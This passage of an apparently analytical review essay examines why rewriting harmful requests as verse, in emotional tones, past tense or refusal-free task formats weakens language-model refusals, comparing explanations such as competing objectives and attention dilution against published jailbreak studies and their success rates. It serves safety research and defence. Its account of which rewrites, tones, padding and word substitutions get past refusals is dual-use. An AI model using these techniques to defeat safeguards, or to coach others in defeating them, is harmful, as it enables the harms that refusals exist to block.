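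This result supports the claim that the penalty contributes to the problem, but most of the successful attacks still worked. The effect was smallest for persuasive rewordings, the attack most similar to a stylistic rewrite. Their success rate fell from 28.75% to 27.00% on the first test set and stayed at 4.00% on the second. The new anchor applied only to harmful prompts in the training data, so its effect may not have spread to reworded ones.

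Wei and colleagues argued that a larger model would not resolve the conflict, because the root cause of the conflict is probably the training objective rather than the amount of data or the model's size. OpenAI has since changed the objective. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used for GPT-5, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, then multiplies the two scores. A clearly unsafe answer therefore scores zero, however helpful it is.

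Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores limits how far helpfulness can outweigh safety. Suppose a refusal that offers safe alternatives scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.5. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0. But if a rewrite disguises the harm enough to raise that safety score to 0.6, the harmful answer's reward rises to 0.6, which is higher than the refusal's. Under this reward, a rewrite has to affect the judgement of safety before extra helpfulness can matter. The penalty for diverging from the reference model can still favour compliance, as before.

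Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained with the new reward was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful ends, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. They also gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, two requests for the same technical information. It refused the more suspiciously worded request and fully answered the other. When GPT-5 was given the request that o3 had answered, it withheld the dangerous details. These comparisons didn't test verse or tone, but they suggest that a model's sensitivity to wording depends partly on what its training rewards.

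### Tasks that leave no room for refusal

If a rival task weakens refusal, adding one to an otherwise unchanged request should raise the attack success rate. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Choices Become Risks* by placing harmful requests in a structured task with no option to refuse. On the Chinese versions, unsafe answers rose from 1.0% to 31.0% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and from 0.0% to 72.3% for the newer DeepSeek-V3.2. Under a stricter count, which required usable harmful detail rather than just a chosen option, the average across all the models rose from 4.7% to 53.4%.

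Unfamiliarity could explain this increase too, since the safety data may have contained few tasks of this kind. A better test came when Chen and colleagues made refusal one of the permitted responses. This barely changed the format, but it let the model complete the task and refuse at the same time. Unsafe answers fell substantially for several of the more capable models, often to near zero. That result fits competing objectives better than a gap in the safety data. Still, mentioning refusal in a prompt may make refusing more likely for other reasons, and Chen and colleagues don't claim to have isolated a single mechanism.

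Adding demands to the task did not always increase compliance. When the task also required a detailed procedure, the average attack success rate on the Chinese requests fell by 21.4 percentage points. In terms of the worked example, the extra demand may have raised the harm penalty more than it raised the reward for helping.

GPT-5 did well on the human-written requests, with a rate of only 1.7% in Chinese, as one might expect from a model whose reward gave no credit for unsafe help. Claude Sonnet 4, from another developer, was close at 5.7%. On requests that GPT-5 had written, its own rate was 82.7%. Those requests may have been more borderline, so the change in reward may not explain why GPT-5 did well on one set and badly on the other.

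There is also evidence of the conflict inside models. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied two open models from 2023 and 2024 under a structural attack. Removing some attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention step) made harmful answers more common, while removing others made them rarer. We would expect such opposing components if the models had competing objectives, but the paper does not show that a change of style shifts the balance between them.

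### Which tones raise unsafe answers

*Say It Differently*, published in November 2025, bears more directly on whether a sympathetic user weakens refusal. It rewrote 512 harmful requests from three test sets in 11 tones. On the HarmBench set, the curious, fearful and compassionate versions drew unsafe answers most often, at average rates of 13.8%, 13.2% and 12.2% across the 16 models. The angry, threatening, scolding and passive-aggressive versions drew them 2.3% to 4.4% of the time. The curious, fearful and compassionate versions also had the highest rates on MultiJail, at just under 7%. On JailbreakHub, tone made little difference, with all 11 rates between 9.7% and 12.8%.

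Distance from plain prose alone does not easily explain this pattern, since a threat is presumably no closer to plain prose than an anxious question. Competing objectives explain it better, but not fully. A desperate plea should seem at least as sympathetic as a curious question, yet the desperate tone drew only 4.7% on HarmBench. Hostility may also make harmful intent more obvious, so the low rates for hostile tones could reflect better recognition of harm rather than a weaker tendency to help.

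Llama-3.2-3B had the largest increase of any model, from 7.0% on the original HarmBench requests to 64.5% on the restyled ones. Llama-3.3-70B rose from 10.5% to 63.0%, Grok 4 from 14.0% to 28.5%, and Qwen2.5-72B only from 1.5% to 7.0%. Most of the 16 models date from 2024. Franco's 2026 rates for persuasively reworded requests to newer Claude models are lower, which suggests that at least some developers have since made progress, though Franco tested persuasion rather than tone.

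These increases probably overstate the effect of any single tone. The restyled rates for the 16 models average 36.1% on HarmBench, but no tone averages more than 13.8%. The most likely reason is that each model's rate counts a request as a success if any of its 11 versions worked. If so, the comparison is between one attempt and 11, and the extra attempts could raise the rate even if tone had no effect. I'd trust the rates for individual tones more than the overall increases.

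The study either kept the original request word for word and surrounded it with emotional language, or had a language model rewrite it completely. Llama-3.2-3B's rate was 62.0% with the original words kept and 64.5% with full rewrites. The alarming words were still there in the first case, so removing them can't be the only way a change of tone defeats refusal. Across all 16 models, however, full rewrites were more effective (36.1% versus 19.8%).

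### Why restoring neutral wording doesn't identify the cause

*Say It Differently* also tested a remedy. GPT-4.1 reworded each restyled request in a neutral tone before the target model received it. These are the average attack success rates across the 16 models, using the full rewrites:

| Test set | Original | Restyled | Returned to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 36.1% | 11.0% |
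| MultiJail | 4.9% | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 48.7% | 5.7% |

The paper presents the drop as causal evidence that style itself, rather than incidental paraphrasing, accounts for a significant part of the successful attacks. Because the rewording is an intervention, the drop does show that it removes something that helps the attacks succeed. On HarmBench and MultiJail, the rates return roughly to where they started, as one would expect if GPT-4.1 had undone only the change of tone.

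Neutralisation sometimes removed more than tone, as the JailbreakHub results show. If it had removed only tone, the success rate there should have returned to about 32%, but it fell to 5.7%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 49.4% for the original prompts, 60.9% after restyling and 7.0% after neutralisation. JailbreakHub draws on prompts that people had shared online to get past refusals. GPT-4.1 may have stripped out their other techniques along with the tone, and may also have softened some requests. If a request had 11 chances to succeed when restyled but fewer after neutralisation, part of the drop comes from the unequal number of attempts.

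Even a perfect neutraliser would not show which explanation is right, because all of them predict that it will work. Distribution shift and mismatched generalization predict more refusals because plain wording is closer to the refusal data. The competing-objectives explanation predicts the same because the rewording removes the sympathetic user or the extra task. Attention dilution also predicts more refusals, provided that the neutral version is shorter or states the harm more directly. Chen and colleagues' test of permitting refusal is more informative because it removes the conflict while leaving most of the prompt alone, whereas a neutraliser reverses every difference between the rewrite and a plain request.

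### Rewrites that add no rival task

Many stylistic rewrites don't give the model an extra task. A question has the same answer whether its tone is nervous or neutral, and a question in the past tense doesn't need interpreting the way a poem does. Wei and colleagues defined competing objectives in terms of prompts that force the model to choose between a forbidden answer and a response that its other training heavily penalizes. Critics can fairly ask which objective competes with refusal when only the tone or tense has changed.

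Defenders of the explanation can reply that no extra task is needed. Every harmful request is already a request for help, so the conflict between helping and refusing exists in plain prose too, and a style only has to change its strength. If human raters or reward models have favoured helpful answers to curious or worried users, training may have rewarded compliance with requests in those tones. *Say It Differently* similarly suggests that its results are partly due to learned links between such tones and cooperative answers.

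The reply works only if the tone raises the reward for complying relative to the reward for refusing. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the reward for every answer to a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a tone that raised both rewards equally would have no effect.

Like distribution shift, this explanation becomes circular if the only evidence that a style raises the reward for complying is that it defeats refusals. Researchers could test it independently by putting harmless questions into the same style and checking whether an open reward model then scores answers further above refusals. If it does, the style raises the reward for complying even when there is no harm to conceal. If the gap changes only for harmful requests, the style is more likely to be obscuring the harm. This test assumes that the reward for helping and the penalty for harm add together,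 as in the worked example, so it would be less suitable for a reward like OpenAI's that multiplies them.

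## The view that harmful words get too little attention

The attention dilution explanation assumes that a model refuses when enough information about the harmful words in a request reaches the point where its answer begins. Because attention weights add up to one, a rewrite that puts more weight on other words could leave too little on the harmful ones to trigger a refusal, even if the model would refuse those words on their own. This could happen without a rival task or a gap in the refusal data.

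### Three claims under one name

People use the term for at least three claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Mechanism | What should weaken refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Longer prompts thin out attention | Every added token takes part of a fixed total | Any filler of the same length |
| Other tokens draw attention away | Tokens with higher scores take a larger share | Text whose tokens score highly, at any length |
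| A demanding form uses up limited capacity | None defined | Any equally demanding task |

The literature often treats length and complexity as one cause. *Overflip* (2026), a study of safety classifiers, defines attention dilution as a loss of performance when a context is too long or too complex and attention spreads over many tokens. This definition covers both a short, difficult poem and a long, simple document, though they might prevent refusal for unrelated reasons.

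Thinning and drawing away both follow from the formula that turns scores into attention weights, but the capacity claim doesn't. A standard model runs the same layers for every token, however difficult the text, and each attention head has its own weights that add up to one, so there is no shared pool of capacity for a sonnet to use up. Anyone who defends the capacity claim has to identify the limited resource it depends on.

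The capacity claim roughly predicts that a form that uses up capacity will also make the model worse at harmless tasks in that form. Zhu and colleagues found that the stronger Claude models lost little accuracy on science questions inside jailbreaks that didn't use ciphers, which doesn't fit that prediction. The ability to notice harm could still suffer first, but nobody has explained why it would.

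### The arithmetic of attention

An attention head gives every visible token a score, s, for how well it matches the position the head is working on. A function called softmax then converts the scores into weights:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T).

The sum runs over all visible tokens. T is the temperature, normally 1. Lowering it concentrates the weight on the tokens with the highest scores.

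Suppose a request has 20 tokens, ten of them harmful, and a rewrite keeps those ten but brings the total to 66. If all tokens have equal attention scores, the harmful ones get 10/20 of the attention in the short prompt and 10/66 in the long one. If each harmful token instead scores 2 higher than the others, it gets as much attention as exp(2), or about 7.39, ordinary tokens. The harmful share of the long prompt is then 73.9/(73.9 + 56), or 57%. Halving the temperature doubles the effective difference in scores to 4.

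| Prompt | Equal scores | Harmful tokens score 2 higher | Same scores, half the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 66 tokens | 15% | 57% | 91% |

A longer prompt reduces the harmful words' share of attention much less when the head already scores those words above the others. More than tripling the prompt's length cuts their share by over two-thirds if all words score equally, but by only about a third if the harmful words score 2 higher than the rest.

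Attention can also move without any change in length. If the harmful tokens in the 20-token prompt stay at 2 but five of the ten harmless tokens rise from 0 to 4, the harmful share falls from 88% to 21%. Halving the temperature now reduces the share further, to 3.5%, because a lower temperature shifts attention toward the highest-scoring tokens, whether or not they are harmful.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that thinning is unavoidable in long enough inputs. If the scores in a head differ by at most δ, no token among n can have a weight above exp(δ/T)/n at softmax temperature T. In an ordinary transformer with a fixed vocabulary, δ is bounded, so every weight approaches zero as tokens are added.

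A short poem might still thin out attention, but the theorem doesn't show that it must. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in the attention heads of Gemma 2B, a small open model from 2024, on a text of about 4,000 tokens, and found an average of 5.69. Since exp(5.69) is about 296, the limit on a single token's weight in a 66-token prompt would be 296/66, which has no effect because a weight can't exceed one anyway. With that δ, the bound starts to matter only above about 300 tokens, and heads with a wider spread of scores could stay focused in much longer prompts.

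### Attention during an attack

The most direct evidence that other tokens draw attention away dates from July 2025. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, studied four open models from 2023 and 2024: Gemma2-9B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For each attention head, they added up the weights on the harmful request just before the model began its answer. They then calculated

attention rate = attention to the request inside the attack / attention to the request alone.

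A rate of 1 means that the surrounding text took nothing away from the request.

The main experiment added a 60-token string to each of 100 harmful requests and optimised the string automatically over 2,000 steps. In Gemma2-9B, the median attention rate fell from about 0.8 at the start to about 0.3 at the end. It also fell substantially in the other three models.

The string was 60 tokens long throughout, so length can't explain the fall from 0.8 to 0.3. At most, it explains the initial fall from 1 to 0.8, which is much smaller than the fall to 0.4 that would result from adding 60 tokens to a 40-token prompt if all tokens had equal scores. These results support the claim that particular tokens draw attention away, and suggest that thinning has a much smaller effect at this length.

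Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in two other kinds of attack. They replaced random parts of the attack text with a placeholder and varied how much they replaced. The more of the original text they kept, the more often the models complied and the less attention the request got. But the placeholders also removed whatever else made the attacks work, so attention could have changed as a side effect without causing the compliance.

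### What sharpening attention does

Hu and colleagues then changed attention directly. Their defence, attention sharpening, lowers the softmax temperature over the user's prompt while keeping the prompt's total attention constant. They compared it with two existing defences on attack prompts that had already succeeded. Token Highlighter weakens selected tokens in the prompt, and SmoothLLM combines the model's answers to several randomly altered copies of the prompt. They measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to harmless requests over those of an older model.

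| Defence | Average attack success rate | Average win rate on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.2% |
| Attention sharpening | 51% | 80.7% |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9% |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1% |

Sharpening roughly halved attack success and reduced usefulness by about 2.4 percentage points. With sharpening, 28% of attacks still succeeded on Gemma and 75% on Mistral. Lower temperatures blocked more attacks but damaged ordinary answers more.

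The 100% baseline makes all three defences look more effective than they are. It is 100% because the test set contained only prompts that had already succeeded, and a second undefended run would probably have scored lower. A separate test avoids this problem by optimising new attacks against each version of the models. Those attacks succeeded on average 42% of the time at the normal temperature, 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. Most of the drop came from the weaker models, such as Qwen2.5-7B, whose rate fell from 63% to 11%.

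Sharpening changes attention directly, which the attack measurements do not, but its success is still ambiguous causal evidence because, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, it could work in two ways. It could put attention back on the harmful request and trigger a refusal. Or it could concentrate attention on the attack text, leaving too little on the request for the model to give a relevant harmful answer. The 20-token example above shows how the second could happen, since sharpening cut the harmful words' share of attention from 21% to 3.5%.

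The attack success rate can't distinguish these two effects, since both count as safe. Only the first would support the view that refusal fails because attention is diluted. Counting refusals separately and measuring attention to the request after sharpening would show which effect dominates. Token Highlighter did about as well without changing the attention formula, so the defence results don't establish attention as the cause.

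### Long inputs and plain filler

The best evidence for distinguishing the effect of dilution from that of length comes from safety classifiers, which are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid harmful passages in neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 classifiers on inputs of about 250 to 32,000 words. As a control, they filled the same lengths with copies of the harmful passage, which makes the input longer without diluting the harm.

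| What fills the input | Harmful inputs caught at about 250 words | At about 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 76.0% | 25.1% |
| Copies of the harmful passage | 85.4% | 67.5% |

Detection fell by 51 percentage points with neutral filler and by 18 with copies, so most of the loss came from the shrinking share of harmful text. In six of the classifiers, neutral filler reduced attention to the harmful passage by a factor of three to five. The inputs grew 128-fold, so attention would have fallen far more if every token had received an equal score.

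Chen, Wu and Hu also tested whether restoring attention restores detection. They picked the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured the harmful passage and multiplied those heads' attention to it by up to eight. Detection rose by 6.4 percentage points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads did not help. Deleting the filler raised detection by 22.5 points, from 47.8% to 70.2%. Attention in those heads therefore has a causal role, but boosting it recovered only part of the detection lost to the filler. Changing more heads might recover more.

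Chat models show a similar loss of detection when asked to find harmful text. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) added harmless sentences to a fixed number of harmful ones, and Llama 3 (2024) became worse at picking out the harmful ones. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, propose a related effect called "refusal dilution", in which long harmless reasoning draws attention away from a harmful request and weakens the model's internal signal for refusal.

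Detecting harm in a long document is a different task from refusing a request. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing refusal. It gave harmful tasks to models acting as agents with tools and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 random tokens. If thinning were the main influence on refusal, padding should have lowered refusal rates in general. Instead, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, and GPT-5's stayed very high. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, or to about half its starting level according to the results section.

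Even Grok's fall is weak evidence for dilution, because its score on harmless tasks dropped to zero at the same length. The model was failing at nearly everything. The rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals may not reflect better safety either, since Hadeliya and colleagues suspect something other than safety training triggered some of them.

Grok's refusal rate began to fall only after about 5,000 tokens of padding, and GPT-4.1-nano's began to rise only after about 10,000. A request rewritten as a poem is usually far shorter than that, so padding of a poem's length would probably have changed these models' refusals very little. However, the study used agents and didn't test padding that short.

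### Whether attention weights explain behaviour

This view assumes that a word's attention weight reflects its influence on the answer, which researchers have disputed. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights often failed to match other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. If the same is true here, a fall in attention to harmful words might make no difference to whether a model refuses.

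Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that those alternative weights were artificial, because Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for each example separately, independently of the trained model that computes them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to make similar predictions with different weights, they found less extreme alternatives. These were also mostly less useful than the original weights when transferred to a simpler model. They argued that attention can provide an explanation without being the only possible one.

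Both papers focused on classifiers with an older design than today's language models. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that a picture of attention can't show whether a pattern drives behaviour or merely accompanies it. To find out, researchers have to change the attention and see whether the behaviour changes.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24% in four small language models. They chose these tokens because other experiments had suggested that they help a model use earlier text. The change had no effect on two models, may have harmed a third, and had mixed effects on the fourth that roughly cancelled out. They concluded that these tokens matter because of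 the information the model has stored at their positions, not because of how much attention they get. The models had no safety training, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only over short distances.

Their intervention changed every head by the same rule, which may be why it did so little. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that heads differ greatly in how well their weights predict a token's influence. A plain average over heads was often unreliable. But when they removed parts of the input, measured the effects and used these to learn how much each head should count, attention predicted influence about as well as methods that need much more computation. The classifier results fit this too, since boosting selected heads helped more than boosting random ones, which didn't help.

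The attention rate in *Attention Slipping* is a median that gives every head equal weight, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.3 could come mostly from heads with no part in refusal, while the heads that matter barely change. The fall in the heads that matter could also be even larger than the median shows. Weighting each head by its measured effect on refusal would make the statistic much more informative.

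*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* provides firmer causal evidence from adversarial suffixes. Copying attention outputs from successful attacks into failed ones changed the models' behaviour. An attention output depends on both the attention weights and the information at each token. The result therefore shows that attention outputs can determine whether a model complies, but not that a low weight on harmful words is the reason.

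### From odd strings and long documents to verse

Most of this evidence concerns optimised strings or very long inputs. An optimised string comes from thousands of steps of searching for whatever defeats refusal, so it's not surprising if it takes an extreme share of attention. Nobody selects the tokens of an ordinary poem that way. A long document can also surround a harmful sentence with thousands of words, far more than a poem of a few stanzas contains.

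Changes of tense are the hardest case for thinning to explain, because they weaken refusal but hardly lengthen a request. If a request with ten harmful tokens grows from 20 tokens to 21, and all tokens have equal attention scores, the harmful tokens' share of the attention falls from 50% to 48%. If the harmful tokens score 2 higher than the rest, their share falls from 88% to 87%. Such a small loss could matter only if the model was already close to complying.

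Drawing away fits changes of tense more easily, because a token's score depends on its context. A past-tense verb might lower the scores of the harmful words around it, which would reduce their share of attention without adding length. But the softmax formula doesn't predict this. Unless someone measures the scores before looking at the refusals, this version has the same circularity problem as distribution shift.

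Complete rewrites are another difficulty for the dilution explanation. *Say It Differently* found that full rewrites defeated refusal more often than versions that kept the original request and surrounded it with emotional language. Dilution fits the second kind better, because the harmful words are still there but make up a smaller share of the prompt. A full rewrite may replace those words altogether, and the attention rate then has no obvious definition because it's unclear which tokens count as harmful. In such cases, the loss of a lexical trigger would be a simpler explanation.

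Dilution also doesn't easily explain why Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the literary benchmark's weapons rewrites so much better than its cyber rewrites. Unless the cyber rewrites were much longer, dilution should have affected both sets about equally. The difference would fit the dilution view if words about weapons get more attention, or if the model can refuse them with less attention. Either could be true, but then the topic would explain much of the difference.

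### What dilution predicts for style

If thinning explains why verse weakens refusal, the same amount of dull prose should weaken it equally. An experimenter could test this by keeping a harmful request word for word and surrounding it with either verse or dull prose, with the same number of tokens before and after the request in both versions. If only the verse weakens refusal, length isn't the cause. Drawing away would still be possible, because verse might contain tokens with higher attention scores than dull prose does.

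If a restyled prompt weakens refusal by thinning attention to the harmful words or drawing it away from them, restoring that attention should restore refusal. Researchers could test this in an open model by taking attention heads already known to affect refusal and raising their weights on the harmful words in a restyled prompt to the level in the plain request. They could also lower those weights in the plain request to the level found in verse, which should make the model comply. If refusal doesn't change in either test, low attention to those words is probably a by-product of the style, even if an attention map of the poem shows a large drop.

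These tests need controls. Raising attention to an equal number of harmless words should not restore refusal, and raising attention to the corresponding words in a harmless poem should not make the model refuse it. As with sharpening, researchers should also count refusals separately from incoherent answers.

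## Which parts of a rewrite change the outcome?

The explanations attribute a model's failure to refuse to different features of a poem: its form, its vocabulary, its length or the task it sets, such as working out what a metaphor stands for. Each therefore predicts that a different edit will restore refusal.

| Ingredient | Explanation that relies on it | Edit that should restore refusal |
|---|---|---|
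| Unfamiliar form | Distribution shift or mismatched generalization, if refusal data lack the style | Turn the verse into ordinary prose but keep its vocabulary |
| Missing trigger words | Distribution shift or mismatched generalization, if refusal depends on vocabulary | Put the harmful words back into the poem |
| Added task | Competing objectives | Drop the task but keep the verse |
| Extra length | Attention dilution by thinning | Shorten the poem |

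In the other version of attention dilution, some tokens draw attention away from the harmful ones. This version doesn't predict which of these parts of the rewrite matters, because unusual words or line breaks could have that effect in a prompt of any length.

### Taking poems apart

The Icaro Lab, which produced the poetry study and the literary benchmark, has since tried to find what in a rewrite makes models answer unsafely. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, 1,197 harmful prose requests from AILuminate and 1,200 verse versions written by another model. Three judge models labelled the answers, and people checked the labels. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 10.44% of the prose requests and 46.92% of the poems.

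They then ran ablations, which remove one component to see what changes. They sorted the features of verse into seven groups: sound patterns, word choice, syntax, rhyme scheme, metre, stanza form and imagery. For each feature or combination of features, they took 30 poems, each paired with its prose original. They removed the feature from poems that had drawn unsafe answers and added it to prose that had drawn safe ones. On average, these edits flipped the outcome in about 16% of cases in each direction.

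Removing the rhyme scheme turned 5 of 30 unsafe cases safe, and adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers. To add the rhyme, Sorokoletova and colleagues had replaced explicit harmful vocabulary with synonyms, and that change mattered in those seven cases, not the rhyme itself.

They therefore tested vocabulary by moving explicit harmful terms from the prose into the poems. This changed the outcomes consistently enough for them to call the effect causal, while substituting fairly neutral terms did not. They report no flip rate for this test, so its effect can't be compared with that of rhyme.

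Sorokoletova and colleagues removed several metrical features from one example poem, and it still drew a harmful answer. The model refused only once nearly all the poetic features were gone. In other versions of the same request, adding or removing figurative language alone made no difference. The researchers conclude that no single device is necessary or sufficient, and that poems succeed because they accumulate irregularities and lose explicit harmful words. Bisconti and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, had written in November 2025 that surface form alone was sufficient. The ablations suggest that vocabulary matters too.

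### What 30 pairs can show

The samples are too small to rank the devices. The 95% confidence intervals are about 7% to 34% for 5 of 30 and 12% to 41% for 7 of 30, so devices with quite different effects could easily produce similar counts.

The removal test also has a selection problem, because every poem in it had already drawn an unsafe answer. An edit could therefore only make the outcome safer or leave it unchanged. Some of those outcomes might have changed after any rewording. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) reports that models sometimes accept one wording of a harmless request and reject a close paraphrase. A control that reworded the poems without removing any device would show how much of the 16% comes from this instability.

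Different devices could have similar flip rates even if vocabulary is the only thing that matters. If most edits change some of the vocabulary, as adding rhyme did, each will flip a modest share of cases. The poems were also 3.3 times as long as the prose on average, and the ablations had no control for length. The meaning may have changed too, because the instructions for converting prose to verse emphasised drawing out the harm as well as changing the form.

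If the ingredients reinforce one another, it is hard to say how much each contributes. Suppose the unsafe rate is 10% for plain prose, 15% for verse that keeps the harmful words, 20% for prose without them and 47% for verse without them. Putting the harmful words back into the poems would cut the rate by 32 points, but taking them out of the prose would raise it by only 10, so the measured effect of vocabulary would depend on whether the test used verse or prose.

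### Verse and safety in the attention features

Sorokoletova and colleagues also checked whether the model's attention reflected a prompt's form and safety. For each prompt, they recorded attention from the first 50 tokens of the answer back to the prompt. At each step and layer, they kept each prompt token's largest weight across the 40 attention heads.

They then averaged these weights for each combination of three stretches of the answer, four groups of layers and six kinds of token, which gave 72 features per prompt. The kinds of token were figurative, harmful, technical, scene-setting, function words (such as articles and prepositions) and punctuation. They used these features to train probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect a property from a model's internal activity.

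| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Accuracy from always guessing the commoner label |
|---|---|---|
| Verse or prose | 98.5% | 50% |
| Safe or unsafe answer, prose only | 67.3% | 50% |
| Safe or unsafe answer, verse only | 65.8% | 53% |

More flexible classifiers did about as well. Sorokoletova and colleagues infer that the model recognises literary form and still fails to apply the right safety behaviour. This counts against the idea that poems succeed because the model doesn't notice they are poems, but none of the four explanations depends on that idea, and mismatched generalization assumes that the model can read verse well.

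The 98.5% may partly reflect length, because a longer prompt tends to leave less attention for each token. Sorokoletova and colleagues averaged over tokens to control for the size of each group, but that doesn't remove this effect. The strongest signs of prose were higher attention to punctuation and function words, as one would expect if the prose prompts were simply shorter. Testing on poems and prose of equal length would show how much the probe depends on form.

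The safety probes are more relevant to attention dilution, because if low attention to harmful words causes unsafe answers, it should help predict which poems succeed. Attention to harmful words was the most informative kind in both verse and prose. But even with all 72 features, the probes were right only about two-thirds of the time, so attention measured this way explains little of why some poems succeed and others fail.

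That weak result does not rule out a causal role for attention. The features include only the strongest head at each token and combine 33 of the 40 layers into one group, so averaging could easily hide a few heads that control refusal.

Attention could also explain why poems draw more unsafe answers than prose without explaining why some poems draw them and others don't. Suppose every poem reduces attention to harmful words by the same amount, and the model then refuses only the most alarming subjects. The loss of attention would cause the whole rise in unsafe answers, but a probe trained only on poems would find no difference in attention between those answered safely and those answered unsafely.

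Even the modest accuracy could overstate attention's role, because most of the 50 tokens come after the model has started to refuse or comply. Some of the attention pattern may therefore be a result of the refusal or compliance, not a cause of it. The study did not change attention to see whether refusal returned. It also tested only one model, with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and a model that works out a poem's meaning before answering might behave differently.

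### Adding and replacing single words

Changing one word at a time leaves less room for confounding. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters, with reasoning turned off in the Qwen models. They added a harm-related word to the end of 130 harmful prompts that each model had answered at least some of the time. The word was unrelated to the request, but refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. A single word can therefore affect refusal even when it adds nothing to the request's meaning.

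Greater attention to the word does not seem to explain this. In Qwen3.5-4B, attention from the end of the prompt was about as strong to harm-related words as to neutral ones. Differences in attention barely predicted changes in refusal. The information that attention heads read from the word still separated harmful words from neutral ones with 92% to 98% accuracy.

Most of the internal shift towards refusal came from the feed-forward parts of the later layers, which process each token's activations separately. This supports the suggestion by Sorokoletova and colleagues that much of the safety-relevant processing happens outside attention. It is also hard to explain with a dilution account based only on the size of the attention weights. But only 8 of this model's 32 layers use the standard attention formula, so the result may not hold for other designs.

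The effect of removing a trigger is harder to test, because the word that names a harm often carries much of the prompt's meaning. When Zhang and colleagues replaced such words in harmful prompts with synonyms that had no harmful associations, refusal fell by 8 to 23 points. They could not find a suitable synonym for about a quarter of the prompts.

Many of the replacements also changed the request. Of two models that had no part in writing them, one judged that 58% preserved the original request, and the other judged that 71% did. Among the replacements that both models accepted, refusal fell by only 1 to 10 points. Replacing an unimportant word changed refusal by at most 4 points.

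Those reductions are much smaller than the 36-point gap between verse and prose on Qwen3-14B. But a poem can replace many alarming words at once, and the models differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to form. Checks on meaning matter, because a good part of the apparent effect of vocabulary disappeared when Zhang and colleagues applied them.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) provides the main evidence against a purely lexical account. Kwon compared harmful requests that contained words from a fixed list of triggers with others from the same test set that did not. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, refused every request in both groups. SmolLM2, also a small 2024 model, refused 66% of the requests with trigger words and 59% of those without. Both models must therefore have responded to more than the listed words.

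Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful request, so its result could hide a moderate effect of vocabulary. The requests without trigger words still stated their aims plainly, while a metaphor may hide the aim as well as the word. Kwon's result is strong evidence that models still refuse when particular words are removed, but weaker evidence that they still refuse when a rewrite replaces all the direct language.

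Researchers have found much larger effects when they changed more at once. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) removed alarming cues from requests and also changed the context of many of them, and average attack success across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%.

### How refusal comes to depend on words

Zhang and colleagues studied finished models, so they couldn't show that safety training had created the sensitivity to words. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested this by training four open models from 2024 that had only been pretrained. They trained every version on the same 256 harmful requests and the same general instruction data, and changed only the answers to the harmful requests, which were a stock refusal sentence, an explanation of the harm, or both.

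When the training answers contained both stock refusal sentences and explanations, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of a set of harmless requests that sounded harmful. When they contained only explanations, it answered 71%. It answered 2% of the requests in one harmful test set either way, but in another the rate rose from 2% to 6%. Kim and Kim argue that repeated stock sentences teach a model to connect refusal with superficial cues. The wording of the training answers can therefore help create lexical triggers, even when the requests stay the same.

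If jailbreaks worked mainly because models depend on such cues, training on explanations alone should have made the models much harder to jailbreak than training on both parts. But average attack success over four test sets was barely lower, at 20% versus 21% for Llama and 15% versus 16% for Mistral. The test sets cover many kinds of attack, so training on explanations alone could still help more against literary rewrites.

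### Changing form while keeping the harmful words

A change in style can weaken refusal even when all the harmful words remain. Zhang and colleagues added single words naming a literary style or manner to 96 harmful prompts for Qwen3.5-4B. Ten such words lowered refusal by an average of 18.6 points compared with neutral words of matching length. Neither missing trigger words nor extra length can explain the drop. *Say It Differently* also found that emotional framing weakened refusal while leaving the original request intact.

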